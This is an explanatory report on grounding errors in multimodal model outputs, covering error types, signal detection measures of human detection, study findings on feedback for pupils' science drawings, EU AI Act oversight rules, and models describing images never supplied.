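# How users detect grounding errors in multimodal model outputs and feedback

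## What grounding errors are and how detection is measured

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, video or audio as well as text and answers in text. Suppose a pupil draws the water cycle, with a sun, three blue arrows rising from the sea, and a cloud dropping rain on a hill. The teacher photographs the drawing and asks a multimodal model for feedback. It replies, "Good work! You have shown clearly how rain falls on the hill. To complete the cycle, add arrows to show water rising from the sea as it evaporates." The drawing already has those arrows. A pupil who trusts the feedback will try to fix something that was right. A teacher who reads only the feedback has no way to notice the error, because the tone is friendly, the science is correct, and a teacher might well give the same advice.

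Grounding is the relation between a claim and the part of the input that supports it. In most research on this subject, the input is an image. A grounding error is a claim about the input that the input contradicts or does not support. Most researchers call these errors hallucinations and define them similarly. *OmniHallu* (2026) counts an output as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the input contradicts or fails to support, and *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same wording. "Hallucination" also covers invented references and false dates in text-only systems, so "grounding error" is the narrower term.

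### Types of error

Bewersdorff, Yuruk and Zhai (2026), in *Simulating Validity*, a study of model feedback on pupils' science drawings, coded four types of grounding error. Applied to the water-cycle drawing, and with plain omission added as a fifth type, their scheme looks like this:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object mismatch | The feedback refers to an object that is not in the drawing | "I like the river running down the hill." The pupil drew no river. |
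| Attribute mismatch | The feedback gives an object a colour, size or state that contradicts the drawing | "Your red arrows stand out well." The arrows are blue. |
| Relation mismatch | The feedback gets a position, direction or connection wrong | "The arrows show rain falling into the sea." The arrows point up. |
| False absence | The feedback treats something as missing, or asks for it, when it is already there | "Add arrows to show water rising from the sea." |
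| Plain omission | The feedback leaves out something that matters and makes no claim about it | The feedback never mentions the sun, which drives the evaporation. |

An omission is not strictly a grounding error because it makes no claim. Mickus and colleagues exclude omissions for this reason, since they ask whether what the model wrote is true of the image, not whether it described everything in the image. To find omissions, a reader has to start from the drawing and check whether the feedback mentions each thing in it. A reader who only compares each sentence of the feedback with the drawing can find every mismatch and every false absence without noticing that the text never mentions the sun.

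False absences can be hard to notice because they are often phrased as advice. "Add arrows" implies that the drawing has no arrows, but it doesn't look like a claim about the drawing. When stated directly, a false absence should be easy to catch for anyone who can see the image, because one look at the arrows refutes "there are no arrows", whereas refuting "there is a river" requires searching the whole drawing.

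Researchers classify these errors differently. Si, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Two Causes, Not One*, use "omission" both for an object that the model fails to mention and for an object whose presence it denies. In their main example, the model was shown a photograph of a person holding a spoon and answered "no" when asked whether the image contained a spoon. That is a false absence, so a figure for "omissions" in such work does not count only things left out. Miscounts and misread text are also classified inconsistently. Rawte, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, treat them as two separate types among eight, and Mickus and colleagues also separate them in a shorter list. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, count both a wrong number of objects and a wrong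 location as object errors, though Bewersdorff and colleagues would probably code the wrong location as a relation mismatch. Comparing the share of "object errors" across papers therefore requires checking their coding rules.

### Errors about the image and errors about the world

Chen and colleagues call a conflict with the input a faithfulness error and a conflict with established knowledge a factuality error. If the feedback on the water-cycle drawing had said "Water evaporates only when it boils," that would be a factuality error, and the reader would need a textbook or some knowledge of physics to detect it. Anyone holding the drawing can check the comment "Your red arrows stand out well," even if they know nothing about evaporation. Both kinds of error can appear in the same sentence, and a correct fact can accompany a grounding error, as in the advice to add arrows because water rises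 when it evaporates.

The line between grounding errors and factuality errors is less clear in practice. Chen and colleagues' examples of factuality errors include one model mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids and another describing the lungs in a chest X-ray as healthy when the patient had COVID-19. In both cases the evidence is in the image, but only a viewer with the right knowledge can use it. Most patients, unlike a radiologist, can't check the claim about the lungs against the X-ray.

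Some claims can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the image, such as a remark about the wind or the smell in a photograph. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of about 104,000 caption sentences that human annotators checked against images. Annotators could mark such sentences "unknown", and the researchers dropped these from the evaluation. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators to count a factual claim that cannot be verified from the image as a hallucination, but to leave expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like" unmarked. The same sentence can therefore count as an error in one dataset and be excluded from the evaluation in another, which is one reason published error rates are hard to compare.

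### Why models make grounding errors

In a typical multimodal model, a vision encoder turns the image into a series of numerical vectors, and a language model combines those vectors with the user's question to produce an answer piece by piece. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing or Knowing?* that the language model has trained on far more text than the paired images and text that teach it to use pictures. Its answers therefore depend on both the image and learned patterns of which words usually follow others. For example, comments on school diagrams presumably often ask for more arrows and labels. If so, those patterns make a request for arrows likely whatever the pupil drew.

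Researchers call this influence the language prior. *VTK-Bench* (2026), a 300-item test, separates it from the influence of misleading text that a user supplies with the image. Misleading text did much less damage in larger models, while the language prior remained the main source of failure.

A model can answer wrongly because a detail never reaches its internal representation of the image, or because the detail is represented but has no effect on the answer. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is not Enough*, call the first a perceptual failure and the second a process failure. They asked five recent models questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs that showed several candidates. Without further instructions, the models committed to a single answer in more than 95% of 457 such cases. When the researchers asked them to list the candidates before answering, the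 rate fell to between 10% and 85%, depending on the model. An answer that lists several cars and then gives the colour of "the car" is unlikely to be a perceptual failure, because the model has already identified the other cars.

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten models doctored pictures such as a blue banana. The models sometimes answered "yellow". The researchers compared each model's internal activity for the blue banana with its activity for an ordinary one. In most of the models, the difference was about as large when the answer was wrong as when it was right, so these models had encoded the blue even when they answered "yellow". Success correlated only weakly with how strongly a model encoded the blue (0.20), but strongly with the final margin between the two competing words (0.85).

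Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They took three small models that almost always failed on pictures of animals with an altered number of legs, and trained an image generator to redraw each picture using only the model's final internal data about it. The generator had trained only on ordinary photographs, so it had not learned to draw extra legs. Even so, human annotators found the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of the redrawn pictures. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds evidence from three models on twelve standard benchmarks. As the researchers gradually blurred the images, a substantial fraction of the models' answers stayed the same and still earned credit.

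This is good evidence that some grounding errors are failures to use what the model has encoded. It is less certain what share of everyday errors such failures explain. The blue bananas and altered animals test coarse properties such as colour and number, in images that researchers built to clash with expectation, and the models were mostly small or already dated. Li and colleagues accept that vision encoders discard fine detail such as textures and small objects, so a model that misses a faint pencil arrow may not have encoded it.

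*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual reasoning tasks and placed 66% of those on still images under perception. Misread orientation and misidentified objects were among the most common causes. This result may conflict less with the other findings than it appears to, because the perception label covers any case where the model misreads something that the scene shows. It does not separate details that the encoder lost from details that the language prior later overrode.

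More specific explanations are still proposals. Si and colleagues argue that a model omits an object when its confidence in the visual evidence is low, and invents one because it often appeared in training with another object, as a sink does with a toilet. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, measured how much the image changed the probability of each successive word and found that this effect weakened as the answer grew longer. They describe their measure as a diagnostic heuristic, and it identified hallucinated words only slightly better than chance (0.59, where 0.5 is chance). Both groups relied on small models from 2023. Bewersdorff and colleagues discuss several such mechanisms as "plausible contributors" and do not claim to have identified a cause.

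### Measuring detection

Whatever produced the error, a reader gets only the finished sentence and has to decide whether to believe it. To measure how well readers do this, a researcher takes a set of claims, establishes which are false, and asks reviewers to flag the ones they think are false. A flag on a false claim is a hit, and a false claim that gets through is a miss. A flag on a true claim is a false alarm. Three measures follow directly:

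- The hit rate is the share of false claims that the reviewer flags.
- The false alarm rate is the share of true claims that the reviewer wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of the reviewer's flags that fall on claims that really are false.

A reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate and has detected nothing. Signal detection theory, a standard framework for judgements under uncertainty, deals with this by measuring two things separately. As *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) sets out, one is how well a person separates signal from noise, and the other is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a signal. Applied to grounding errors, the ability to tell false claims from true ones is discrimination, and its usual measure is d' (pronounced "d prime"):

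d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If a reviewer flags true and false claims equally often, d' is 0. The criterion c measures how readily a reviewer flags claims, whether true or false. It equals minus one half of the sum of the same two z values, and is negative for a reviewer who tends to flag claims and positive for one who tends not to.

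In a hypothetical case, a model's feedback on a stack of drawings contains 100 claims, 10 of them false. Reviewer A reads the feedback as usual. Reviewer B has just heard that the model makes a lot of mistakes and reads it with suspicion.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged (of 10) | 6 | 8 |
| True claims flagged (of 90) | 9 | 36 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 40% |
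| Precision | 40% | 18% |
| Discrimination (d') | about 1.5 | about 1.1 |
| Criterion (c) | about 0.5 | about −0.3 |

B catches more errors than A but is worse at discriminating between errors and true claims. B flags 36 true claims, and fewer than one in five of B's flags is right. If a study reported only the hit rate, the warning would look like a success. A lower standard of evidence alone would not produce this result. If A had become readier to flag with no loss of discrimination, catching 8 errors would have meant about 22 false alarms rather than 36.

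Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of detection here. Reviewer A judges 87 of the 100 claims correctly and reviewer B judges 62 correctly, but a reviewer who never flags anything would get 90 right.

B can still be the better reviewer. It misses two fewer errors than A but raises 27 more false alarms, so it is preferable when one missed error is worse than about 13 or 14 unnecessary checks. That may well be true for a medicine label, but probably not for a water-cycle drawing.

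Researchers use d' to avoid mistaking a habit of giving one answer for skill at detection. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a training session where analysts looked at 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. Higher accuracy afterwards might have come from a new habit of answering "AI", so the researchers calculated d' and c before and after the training to measure skill and habit separately.

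The d' measure assumes that a reviewer's impressions of true and of false claims vary by the same amount. It also can't be calculated when someone scores 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual correction adds half a unit to each count, which can change d' substantially. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), it lowered the d' of one model with a perfect hit rate from 5.50 to 3.41. A very high d' from a small study may therefore depend heavily on the correction.

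The labels can also change meaning between studies. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice from an AI system and a false alarm is accepting wrong advice. Both rates cover only cases where the person at first disagreed with the system. A high false alarm rate in that study is therefore a sign of over-reliance on the system, whereas for reviewers A and B it is a sign of too much suspicion.

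### How a study's design changes its result

Regardless of participants' skill, a study's results can change depending on whether participants can see the image, whether they know to look for errors, and how common the errors are.

Participants who cannot see the image, because they are blind or because the researcher shows them only the text, can check a claim only against their own knowledge and the rest of the text. A low score then shows that the text contained few clues to its errors. It is not evidence that people who can see the image would do badly, nor is a high score among people who can see the image evidence that those who cannot would do well.

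Instructions matter because people outside a study are rarely looking for errors. The teacher with the stack of drawings, for example, wants to return them by Friday. Participants whose only task is to find false claims give each claim more attention. They also expect some claims to be false, which makes them behave more like reviewer B. The hit rate from such a study is probably closer to an upper limit than to the rate in ordinary use.

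Precision depends on how common errors are, even if a reviewer's hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same. In the captions that Saito and colleagues collected, 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences contained an error, against 26.6% for ShareGPT, an older captioning model. If reviewer A's two rates stayed the same, 68% of A's flags would be right on the ShareGPT captions, 29% on the GPT-5 captions, and 86% in an experiment where half the claims were false. Researchers have good reason to raise the frequency of errors, since a random sample may contain too few to study. When Mickus and colleagues drew model outputs at random, most annotations marked no error, even though the questions came from collections that include images and questions designed to trip models up. But a reviewer who looks dependable in an experiment where errors are common can produce mostly false alarms on a good model's output.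 The reviewer may also become less watchful when errors are rare, which would lower the hit rate as well.

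## Three views on who should catch the errors

A reviewer who grows less watchful as errors become rarer is a weak safeguard, but a better one isn't obvious. In the water-cycle case, the teacher could check the feedback against the drawing before the pupil reads it, the software could show the teacher which comments are doubtful, or the software could withhold the request for arrows because it cannot confirm that they are missing. Researchers have argued for all three, and several argue for more than one. They broadly agree that grounding errors sound convincing, but differ over how much readers can be expected to do about them.

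### People as the final check

Bewersdorff and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models "should only operate under human oversight" when they give feedback on pupils' drawings. In practice, a teacher would read the feedback before it reached the pupil. They had told the model to list a drawing's contents before commenting on it, but it still made too many errors to give pupils feedback directly. They also worry about which pupils the errors affect, because false absences were more common on the more accomplished drawings in their sample.

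A teacher also knows things that a photograph of the drawing doesn't show, such as what the class covered last week and what this pupil usually means by a wavy line. The teacher knows how serious a mistake would be, while a model given only the image can't distinguish a practice sheet from an exam.

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest defence of people as checkers. The researchers interviewed blind people in the United States who regularly use phone apps that read text aloud or describe what the camera sees. They borrow the idea of "misfitting" from the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson. A wheelchair user "misfits" a building that has only stairs but "fits" one with lifts. The misfit is between the person and the building, and people who experience it often become resourceful. Alharbi and colleagues argue that blind people misfit computer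 vision in the same way, because developers build it mainly for sighted people and from sighted people's pictures. Through long use, blind people have become "knowers and experts" on its mistakes. On this account, the app's output is only a starting point, and checking it is part of how a blind person gains visual information.

The app described the picture on one participant's T-shirt as an animal, but it was an Apsara, a crowned woman from Cambodian dance. The participant could reject the description without seeing the shirt because they knew they owned none with an animal on it, information the model lacked.

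Interviews like these are good evidence that blind users are skilled at checking, but weaker evidence of how many errors they catch, because people can only describe the errors they noticed.

### The legal requirement of human oversight

As currently written, *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically.

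Most of these powers help only someone who has already noticed a problem. A teacher can easily delete a comment about missing arrows after seeing that the arrows are there. The article sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch, and it prescribes a check on a particular output in only one case. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, which recognises people at a distance, before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

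The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness duty, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Time pressure is one example of context. A provider can warn a teacher who wants to return a stack of drawings by Friday about over-reliance, but cannot give the teacher time to look at each drawing twice.

The duty also covers only some classroom feedback. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a guide to which educational tools are high-risk, the rules cover a learning assistant if teachers use its reports to help decide grades, but not a pronunciation tool if only the learner uses its feedback. By the same reasoning, the water-cycle feedback would probably need human oversight if it counted towards a grade, but not if it were purely for practice. There may then be no teacher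 reading it, so only the pupil could catch the error.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements among its reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new date as December 2027 for the group of uses that includes education.

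### Better tools for the people who check

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, start from the same checking habits that Alharbi and colleagues describe, but doubt that people can keep them up. Running a photograph through several apps or finding a sighted person takes time, and touch doesn't help with a picture on a screen. They propose that software do the comparing. Their prototype asks several models the same question several times and shows where the answers differ, so "the chair is red" may become "the chair is red, pink, or magenta".

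Their case rests partly on the length of modern descriptions. A paragraph about a chart may get the type of chart right and one price wrong, and readers could not tell which part to doubt from a single confidence rating for the whole paragraph. Their case also rests on questions that have no single right answer. A model may confidently say that an outfit matches when people would disagree. Someone getting dressed for an interview may well want to hear the range of opinion, and a system that withheld its answer because of uncertainty would be of little use.

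*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of unaided readers, which is that a good explanation can persuade them to accept a wrong answer. In its main example, a model is asked what time of day a photograph shows. It wrongly answers "noon", citing a clock on a building and shadows that supposedly show the sun at its highest. A reader who can't see the photograph has good reason to believe this. But the shadows don't show that, and the explanation never gives the time on the clock, which would settle the question. The paper therefore proposes showing readers two scores with each explanation, one for how well its details match the image and one for how well it rules out the other possible answers.

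Both proposals leave the decision with the person, who still supplies the purpose and the context, but they change how much the person has to notice unprompted. For the water-cycle drawing, a display of this kind might show the teacher that some answers contain praise for the arrows rising from the sea while others contain a request to add them. The teacher would then know which comment to check and where to look.

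### Systems that withhold what they cannot ground

Anders Søgaard, a professor of natural language processing at the University of Copenhagen, puts more of the burden of catching errors on the system. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports his argument and opens with a woman with a visual impairment holding two almost identical medicine boxes. She asks her phone which is which, gets a quick and certain answer, and follows it. She later double-checks and finds out that the answer was wrong.

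Nothing in the answer gave her a reason to check sooner. Søgaard objects that models sound equally sure whether they are reading a clear label or guessing at a blurred one. He adds that errors are most likely in complex situations, where people most need help and find it hardest to sense that an answer is uncertain. He therefore wants systems that can abstain when the image does not contain enough information, which he considers at least as important for an assistive tool as being able to answer.

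The study behind his remarks, *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025), included a survey of people with visual impairments, who often said that they struggle to verify what an AI system tells them. This is compatible with the skill that Alharbi and colleagues found, since people can be good at checking and still meet many claims they have no way to check. Karamolegkou and colleagues also asked models questions that a video could not answer. When asked what a parcel said, one model answered "Amazon" even though the footage did not show enough to tell, and a user expecting a delivery might easily believe that answer.

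For feedback on drawings, Bewersdorff and colleagues sum up the same idea as "generate only what can be grounded". They suggest that a system should first record the objects in the drawing, their attributes and their relations in a structured form, then check each comment against that record. The record for the water-cycle drawing would include three blue arrows pointing up from the sea. If the system drafted a comment asking the pupil to add those arrows, the comment would contradict the record and the system would drop it. Where the drawing was too unclear, the system would not comment. This protection would not depend on anyone's attention, so a tired teacher and a pupil working alone would benefit equally.

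A system that abstains too readily also causes problems. Someone choosing between two tins in the kitchen may prefer a doubtful answer to none, because shaking the tin will help to confirm it. The system would also be setting how much doubt is acceptable, which is the very judgement that defenders of human checking want to leave to the user. Hildebrandt suggests that a good system might help the user to take a new photo or ask a better question, and abstaining in this way would reduce the conflict.

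### Where the views overlap

Bewersdorff and colleagues argue for both human oversight and systems that withhold. These are compatible if oversight is for the models schools have now and withholding is for better systems later. Søgaard also wants models to signal their uncertainty in time for users to act on it, which supports better displays. Article 14 mentions "human-machine interface tools" as a means of oversight.

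Alharbi and colleagues want apps to support the checking that blind people already do, for instance by saving earlier descriptions for comparison. They also question whether blind people should have to do this work, or want to. One participant, speaking of systems that consistently misjudge people's race or ethnicity, did not care why the systems were wrong and wanted somebody to fix them.

He and colleagues leave the person to judge the output, but one of their scores comes from a verifier, a second model that answers yes-or-no questions about the image. Their display can therefore only be as good as the verifier.

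### The questions that divide them

Much of the remaining disagreement turns on four questions of fact.

Whether false claims are worded differently from true ones matters most to readers who have only the text. If false claims differ in length, detail or hedging, these readers could learn to spot them, and leaving the check to people would look more reasonable. If the difference is too faint for readers to notice, software might still detect it and warn them. If there is no difference, these readers have only their own knowledge to go on, which would strengthen the case for displays that bring in other evidence or systems that withhold claims.

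Human oversight would look sound if teachers with the drawing in front of them, and no more than the usual time, caught most of the false comments. If they missed many because they never looked back at the drawing, a display that directed them to the right part of it might help. If they looked and still accepted the false comments, the case for withholding comments would be stronger. More training is unlikely to solve the problem if specialists follow wrong suggestions about as often as beginners do.

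Chen, Iyer and Pavel report that participants who saw variations identified more unreliable claims and also judged the descriptions less reliable overall. These participants may have become better at telling true claims from false ones, or they may have become more suspicious of all claims, like reviewer B. If readers reject more false claims and still accept the true ones, better tools are worth building. If they reject more of both, a plain warning might have worked as well, and withholding the doubtful claims would spare readers the extra checks, provided the software can identify them.

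A verifier is less useful if it fails on the same cases as the model it checks. If a model makes a false comment on one drawing in ten, and a verifier independently misses one false comment in ten, a false comment gets through on one drawing in a hundred. But if the verifier misreads the same drawings as the model, false comments get through on nearly one in ten. This is a particular worry when the model wrongly says that something is missing, because a verifier that also overlooks the arrows in a drawing will confirm that they are absent.

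An interviewee in Alharbi and colleagues' study made a similar objection to confidence ratings, saying that the AI "is relying on its own measurements" and cannot compare its reading with the original document. The concern also applies to He and colleagues' study. Their default verifier, GPT-4o, is one of the three models whose explanations they score, so in part of the study it checks its own explanations. They audited the scores with expert annotations and other verifiers.

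If models fail independently of one another, that would favour systems that withhold claims and make displays built on several models more trustworthy. If they fail on the same cases, their agreement is weak evidence that a claim is true, and the check would have to come from someone who can look at the drawing or who knows what is in the wardrobe.

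## Whether wording and tone reveal an error

Readers who have only the text could catch grounding errors if false claims sounded different from true ones. Bewersdorff and colleagues tested this on feedback about science drawings. They marked the errors by comparing the feedback with the drawings, then looked for differences in wording between feedback with errors and feedback without them.

### Errors in feedback on science drawings

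The study used 150 drawings from a middle-school unit on kinetic molecular theory, which explains everyday events by the movement of tiny particles. The drawings covered three levels of competence and five topics: red dye spreading, a balloon expanding or contracting, a solid heating up, water condensing, and water boiling.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote feedback on each drawing twice. With the direct prompt, it commented straight away, and with the list-first prompt, it had to list what the drawing contained first. Of the 300 pieces of feedback, 124 (41%) contained at least one grounding error.

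| Type of error | Direct prompt (150 pieces) | List-first prompt (150 pieces) |
|---|---|---|
| Object mismatch | 7 (4.7%) | 8 (5.3%) |
| Attribute mismatch | 11 (7.3%) | 4 (2.7%) |
| Relation mismatch | 22 (14.7%) | 10 (6.7%) |
| False absence | 58 (38.7%) | 40 (26.7%) |
| At least one error | 74 (49.3%) | 50 (33.3%) |

Some pieces contained several types of error, so the first four rows add up to more than the last.

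False absences, or claims that something is missing when it is present, appeared in 98 of the 124 flawed pieces of feedback. For example, a pupil who drew a heated solid might be told to add arrows showing that the particles vibrate, when the drawing already has those arrows.

The list-first prompt reduced three of the four types of error. Bewersdorff and colleagues suggest that a list keeps the evidence accessible while the model writes its comments. The list cannot help if it is wrong, because the comments then build on the mistake. That may be why the fourth type, object mismatches, did not fall, although there were so few of them that the study could easily have missed a modest change.

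Feedback on better drawings contained more false absences, averaging 0.13 per piece at the lowest drawing level, 0.33 at the middle level and 0.50 at the highest. The other three error types together rose much less, from 0.17 to 0.24. A detailed drawing gives the model more to overlook, so the increase doesn't mean the model reads each part of a good drawing less accurately.

False absences also varied by topic, averaging 0.50 per piece for condensing water and 0.19 for boiling water. A teacher who found the feedback reliable on one assignment would therefore have little reason to trust it on the next.

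### Whether the wording differed

Bewersdorff and colleagues measured the length of each piece of feedback and used word lists to count physical terms, spatial terms and hedges (words that express doubt). If concrete and confident wording were a sign of accuracy, the flawed feedback should have contained fewer physical and spatial terms and more hedges.

The differences were small, and for hedges they were inconsistent. With the list-first prompt, hedges made up 0.24% of the words in flawed feedback and 0.20% in sound feedback. With the direct prompt, they made up 0.06% in flawed feedback and 0.11% in sound feedback. After the researchers controlled for the topic, the level of the drawing and the prompt, none of the three word counts was reliably associated with errors. They also divided the list-first feedback into four groups by how visually grounded it sounded, and found no reliable trend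 in errors across the groups.

The researchers tested how much the text features together helped a statistical model identify flawed feedback, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the share of pairs, each with one flawed and one sound piece of feedback, in which the model rates the flawed piece as more likely to be flawed, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that used only the topic, the level of the drawing and the prompt reached 0.746. Adding the text features raised this to 0.755, or about one more correct pair in every hundred.

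Length was the only feature reliably associated with errors, and only with false absences. Each extra word was associated with 4.6% higher odds of a false absence, or about 57% higher odds for ten extra words. With the direct prompt, 39% of pieces contained a false absence, so a piece ten words longer than usual would have about a 50% chance of containing one. Longer feedback probably contains more suggestions, and any of them could be for something that is already there.

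Even so, length would have been a poor guide. Feedback with errors was on average only about three words longer than error-free feedback from the same prompt. The list-first prompt also produced longer feedback than the direct prompt, about 90 words against 76, but with fewer errors, so a reader who distrusted the longer feedback would have preferred the worse prompt. Readers also can't tell from length which sentence is wrong.

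### What the word counts leave open

This is good evidence against a simple software filter that passes feedback because it sounds specific, but weaker evidence about people, because the study did not test any readers. A teacher might notice things a word list would miss, such as a comment that contradicts an earlier one or praise for something the class hasn't covered.

The hedges were also too rare to help readers find many errors. The reported percentages work out at roughly one hedging word for every 15 pieces from the direct prompt, or about ten in all 150. Even if each of those ten had been in a different flawed piece, a reader who doubted every hedged piece would have found only 10 of the 74 that contained errors. The list-first prompt produced about one hedge for every five pieces. Spatial terms were also rare, at less than one for every four pieces. GPT-5.1 seldom expressed doubt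 in this feedback, so the study can't show whether hedges would be informative in the output of a model that used them more often.

A word list may also misclassify politeness as doubt. A teacher who is certain that the arrows are missing could still write "You might add some arrows" to be polite.

What a comment asks the pupil to do might also be a clue, though the researchers did not test this. Most of the flawed feedback wrongly described something in the drawing as missing, so a teacher with little time could start by checking every request to add something. Many of these requests are presumably justified, so the text alone wouldn't reveal an error, but the teacher would have fewer comments to compare with the drawing.

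### Newer models

There appears to be no comparable study of feedback on drawings by a model newer than GPT-5.1, which several later models have overtaken. The closest benchmark is *SketchJudge* (2026), which includes GPT-5. It tests whether models correctly grade hand-drawn diagrams against a reference diagram and choose the right errors from a fixed list. A model could do well on it and still write comments that don't match the drawing.

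Tests of other visual tasks suggest that newer models still misread images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 problems that involve scanning an image or following something through it, such as counting connected shapes. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. *CueClash* (2026) asked leading models where objects were relative to each other in three-dimensional space. The models, including Claude Opus 5.5, tended to give answers that followed the objects' positions in the flat picture, though the researchers ran them at a low reasoning setting.

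Neither result gives an error rate for classroom feedback, because counting shapes in a deliberately difficult image is much harder than noticing three blue arrows, and depth matters little in a flat drawing. The 49% and 33% rates and the finding about wording are also specific to GPT-5.1. A newer model could do considerably better, and its developer could train it to express doubt more often.

### Why false comments seem plausible

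A reader who can't compare a comment with the drawing will probably judge it by whether it sounds right. This would expose a random mistake, such as praise for a giraffe in the feedback on the water-cycle drawing. But when a model misses or doesn't use part of a drawing, it tends to fill the gap with what is usual in such drawings, and a teacher who has marked many water cycles has much the same idea of what is usual. If pupils often forget the arrows, the model is more likely to produce a request for them, and the teacher is more likely to find that request sensible.

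Suppose, for illustration, that feedback on a stack of drawings contains 100 comments, 10 of them false, and that the teacher finds 81 of the 90 true comments plausible.

| | If errors are random | If errors follow what is usual |
|---|---|---|
| True comments that seem plausible | 81 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| False comments that seem plausible | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Share of plausible comments that are false | about 1% | 10% |

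If errors are random, a comment that seems plausible is very likely to be true. But if errors follow what is usual, 10% of the plausible comments are false, the same share as among all the comments. A teacher who relied on plausibility alone then couldn't tell true comments from false ones (a d' of zero in signal detection), but might still feel that each comment had passed a check.

The same habit can make true comments look wrong. If a pupil drew the sea as a bathtub, a teacher who hadn't looked at the drawing might find an accurate comment about the bathtub odd and delete it.

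To check a model's guess independently, a user needs information that did not shape the guess, such as the drawing itself or, for the Apsara T-shirt, the owner's knowledge of their own clothes. General knowledge of what people wear would not have revealed the T-shirt error, because animals on T-shirts are common.

Some evidence supports the part of this account about models, including the finding that models called a blue banana yellow. Bewersdorff and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that models fall back on familiar teaching advice when the visual evidence is weak or hard to keep track of.

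The part about readers seems untested. An experiment could test it by giving teachers the feedback without the drawings and asking them to rate how plausible each comment is. If false comments were rated as high as true ones, the account would be right about readers. If false comments got lower ratings, teachers would be picking up something the word lists missed.

An error can leave the rest of an answer intact. *ScienceArena* (2026) tested models on recent science olympiads. In one physics problem, a human expert judged that GPT-5 had the theory right but had read the wrong point on a graph. A physicist who saw only the theoretical argument would have found nothing wrong with it.

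*Sketch2Feedback* (2026) describes software that checks students' circuit diagrams against a set of rules and writes feedback from templates, each of which names a fault and suggests a specific repair. The feedback scored 5.0 out of 5 for how easily a student could act on it, but it had the same practical form when the fault did not exist. Clear, practical advice therefore does not show that the software has read the diagram correctly.

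### Detailed descriptions of images that were never supplied

A reader might still trust a comment that mentions a very specific detail, such as a number plate or the position of a shadow, because it seems hard to produce without looking. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, by asking models about images without supplying any. They call a confident answer under these conditions a mirage.

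Their test contains 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they answered confidently more than 60% of the time without mentioning that the image was missing. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models gave such answers 90% to 100% of the time.

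Some of the answers were very precise. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342", and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each listed the features a student would use to recognise that tissue. Gemini 3 Pro identified the language of a newspaper as Spanish and quoted its headlines, but on a lower reasoning setting it identified the language as Chinese. Comparing the two answers would reveal that something was wrong, but an ordinary user sees only one.

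The invented medical findings complicate the idea that models fill gaps with what is usual. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. "Normal" was among the most frequent single answers, but the model named diseases more often in total, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Most moles are harmless, so these answers don't match what is usual among patients, though they may match what is usual in medical writing, which deals mostly with disease. A doctor who knows how rare melanoma is might have more reason to doubt the diagnosis than a worried patient, who may have taken the photograph because they feared melanoma.

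The 60% figure calls for some caution. GPT-5 judged the answers, and the researchers counted every answer that it did not flag as uncertain or as mentioning a missing image, so a confident one-line answer counted as much as a detailed description. In another study of the same problem, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), both automated judges overestimated the overall rate of mirages compared with human judgements. Asadi and colleagues also found that the models' public apps noticed missing images more often than the versions for software developers, but this advantage disappeared when the message stated that it had one attachment.

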